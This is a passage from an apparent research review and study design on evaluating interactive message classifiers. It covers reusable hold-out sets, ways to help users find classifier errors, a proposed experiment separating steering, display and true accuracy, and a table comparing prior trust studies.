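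The sample needs to include enough of the easy messages. If it included only five of the 800, each would stand for 160, and one error among them would lower the estimated accuracy by 16 points. The weighted estimate also applies only to a fixed classifier. If the model retrains between questions, the results come from different versions, and pooling them mixes early performance with current performance.

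### Using a hold-out set more than once

A sealed test set can give one final score, but a user also wants to know how she is doing during training. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *The Reusable Holdout*, proposed a way to report scores repeatedly without revealing much about the hold-out set. The program calculates each score on both the training set and the hold-out set. If the two are close, it shows only the training score, so the user learns little about the hold-out items. If they differ by more than a threshold, it shows the hold-out score with a small random error added. It also varies the threshold at random and stops after revealing a fixed number of hold-out scores.

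They tested this on simulated data with random labels, so no classifier could really be more than 50% accurate. When they repeatedly used an ordinary hold-out set to choose features, the classifier appeared to be about 63% accurate on that set. With their method, the reported accuracy stayed close to 50%.

The proof assumes that the hold-out items are a random sample of the data of interest and that the user sees only the program's answers about them. It also needs a large hold-out set, and the simulation used 10,000 items. A personal message sorter might have 100, and its scores already vary by about 4 points through luck. Adding enough random error to protect such a small set would hide most of the improvements the user wants to see.

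### Helping users find the errors

An audit tells a user how often the classifier is wrong, but it is a slow way to find out where. In *You Are the Only Possible Oracle*, Groce, Kulesza and colleagues (2014) tested three rules for choosing messages that a user should check:

- those the classifier is least confident about;
- those least similar to its training examples;
- those with the fewest of the 20 most informative words.

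In simulations with newsgroup posts, news stories and emails, all three rules for choosing which outputs to check found more errors than random checks. One news classifier was wrong on only 3.5% of stories, but on 63% of the least confident outputs checked. Checking typical examples of each category, as users might do on their own, usually found no more errors than checking at random.

The low-confidence rule can't find errors that the classifier makes with high confidence. In three of six combinations of data and algorithm, choosing messages unlike the training examples found more of these errors than random checks did. This method did poorly with the naive Bayes classifier for newsgroups. Groce and colleagues suspect that most of that classifier's errors were on messages that were ambiguous because the newsgroups overlapped, rather than on unfamiliar ones.

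Groce and colleagues then asked 48 people to check a classifier that had misfiled 30 of 200 messages. In ten minutes, people found an average of 12.2 errors with the low-confidence rule and 6.5 without help. The program also applied each judgment to similar messages with the same predicted label, so about 55 checks covered 117 messages. Of the labels it inferred to be right, 92% matched the recorded newsgroup, but of those it inferred to be wrong, only 19% differed from it.

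Participants' approvals also matched the record 92% of the time. If a user made mistakes at the same rate in an audit, about 7 of the 85 outputs she counted as right would be wrong.

These checks are meant to find errors, so they give a poor estimate of accuracy. Someone who took the checks on the news classifier as a fair sample would put its accuracy at 37%, when it was actually 96.5%. The researchers did not ask participants to estimate accuracy, so we don't know whether finding more errors improved their judgment or made them too pessimistic.

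### A study that separates steering, display and true accuracy

When people test an interactive system as a whole, they can't easily tell whether the algorithm, the user or the display caused the result. Boukhelifa and colleagues call this the attribution problem. A study could get around it by recording real training sessions and replaying them to other people, who would take one of three roles:

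- Steerers label 60 messages that the sorter asks about, and it really retrains after every ten.
- Labellers see a recording of a steerer's session and label the same messages, but know that the sorter learns only from the steerer.
- Watchers see the same recording and label nothing.

All three people judge the same classifier, and the researchers don't have to deceive anyone. Comparing steerers with labellers would show the effect of having control over the classifier, and comparing labellers with watchers would show the effect of doing the labelling.

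Half the participants see only the predicted labels, and the other half also see a running score on the messages labelled so far. The researchers assign displays to labellers and watchers at random, regardless of which display the steerer had. A steerer's display can change how they steer, and so how accurate the classifier becomes, but watchers see a recording, so their display can't affect its accuracy. If watchers with the running score estimate higher accuracy than watchers without it, the display has changed their beliefs about equally accurate classifiers.

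Half the sessions start with 10 labelled messages and half with 200, so that true accuracy varies. The researchers measure each final classifier on 1,000 sealed messages, which gives a standard error of about 1 percentage point. The query policy stays the same throughout, but a later study could vary it, since *Tradeoffs in Sampling and Search for Early Stage Interactive Text Classification* treats the choice of examples, the display of performance and the user's own searches as separate parts of a labelling system.

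After training, everyone answers "Out of 100 new messages, how many will it file correctly?" and fills in a trust questionnaire. They then judge 60 random new messages. For each one, they read only the subject line and choose a category. They then see the sorter's label, state the probability that the label is right, and keep or change their answer. If they could read the full message, nearly everyone would know the right category, and their answers would show little about how much they relied on the sorter. Payment depends on the Brier score, which pays people most, on average, for stating what they believe. Nobody learns the right answers until the end.

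These answers would provide every measure described above. With about 200 people for each combination of role and display, or 1,200 in all, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between two roles in the display's effect. The study could not observe when people choose to stop training, because everyone sees the same number of messages. The researchers could partly make up for this by asking participants after each update whether the sorter is ready to use.

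The main studies have used only some of these measures. In the table, "real" steering includes rewriting a prompt, and the reliance column shows whether researchers looked at right and wrong outputs separately.

| Study | Steering | Percentage estimate of accuracy | Rating | Reliance on right and wrong outputs | Source of true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeycutt and colleagues | Sham | After each round | Trust | No | Set by the researchers |
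| Smith-Renner and colleagues | Sham | No | Trust and accuracy | No | Test set |
| Iuzzolino and colleagues | Sham | No | Trust | Only total labels changed | Set by the researchers |
| Ghai and colleagues | Real | No | Trust | Partly | Held-out records |
| Wu and colleagues, second study | Real | No | Accuracy of the displayed score | No | Test set |
| Bhattacharya and colleagues | Real | No | Trust | No | Medical records |
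| He and colleagues | Real | No | Satisfaction | No | Each user's own labels |
| Fiebrink and colleagues, cellist | Real | No | Quality of each version | No | Cross-validation only |
| Groce and colleagues | Real | No | Success in finding errors | Only errors found | Recorded newsgroups |
| Yang and colleagues | None | No | Trust | Yes | Known species |
| Yin and colleagues | None | No | Trust | Only total switches | Set by the researchers |
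| Ventura and colleagues | None | Yes | Trust | No | Known diagnoses |
| Schemmer and colleagues | None | No | Trust | Yes | Set by the researchers |
| Steyvers and colleagues | None | For each answer | None | No | Known answers |
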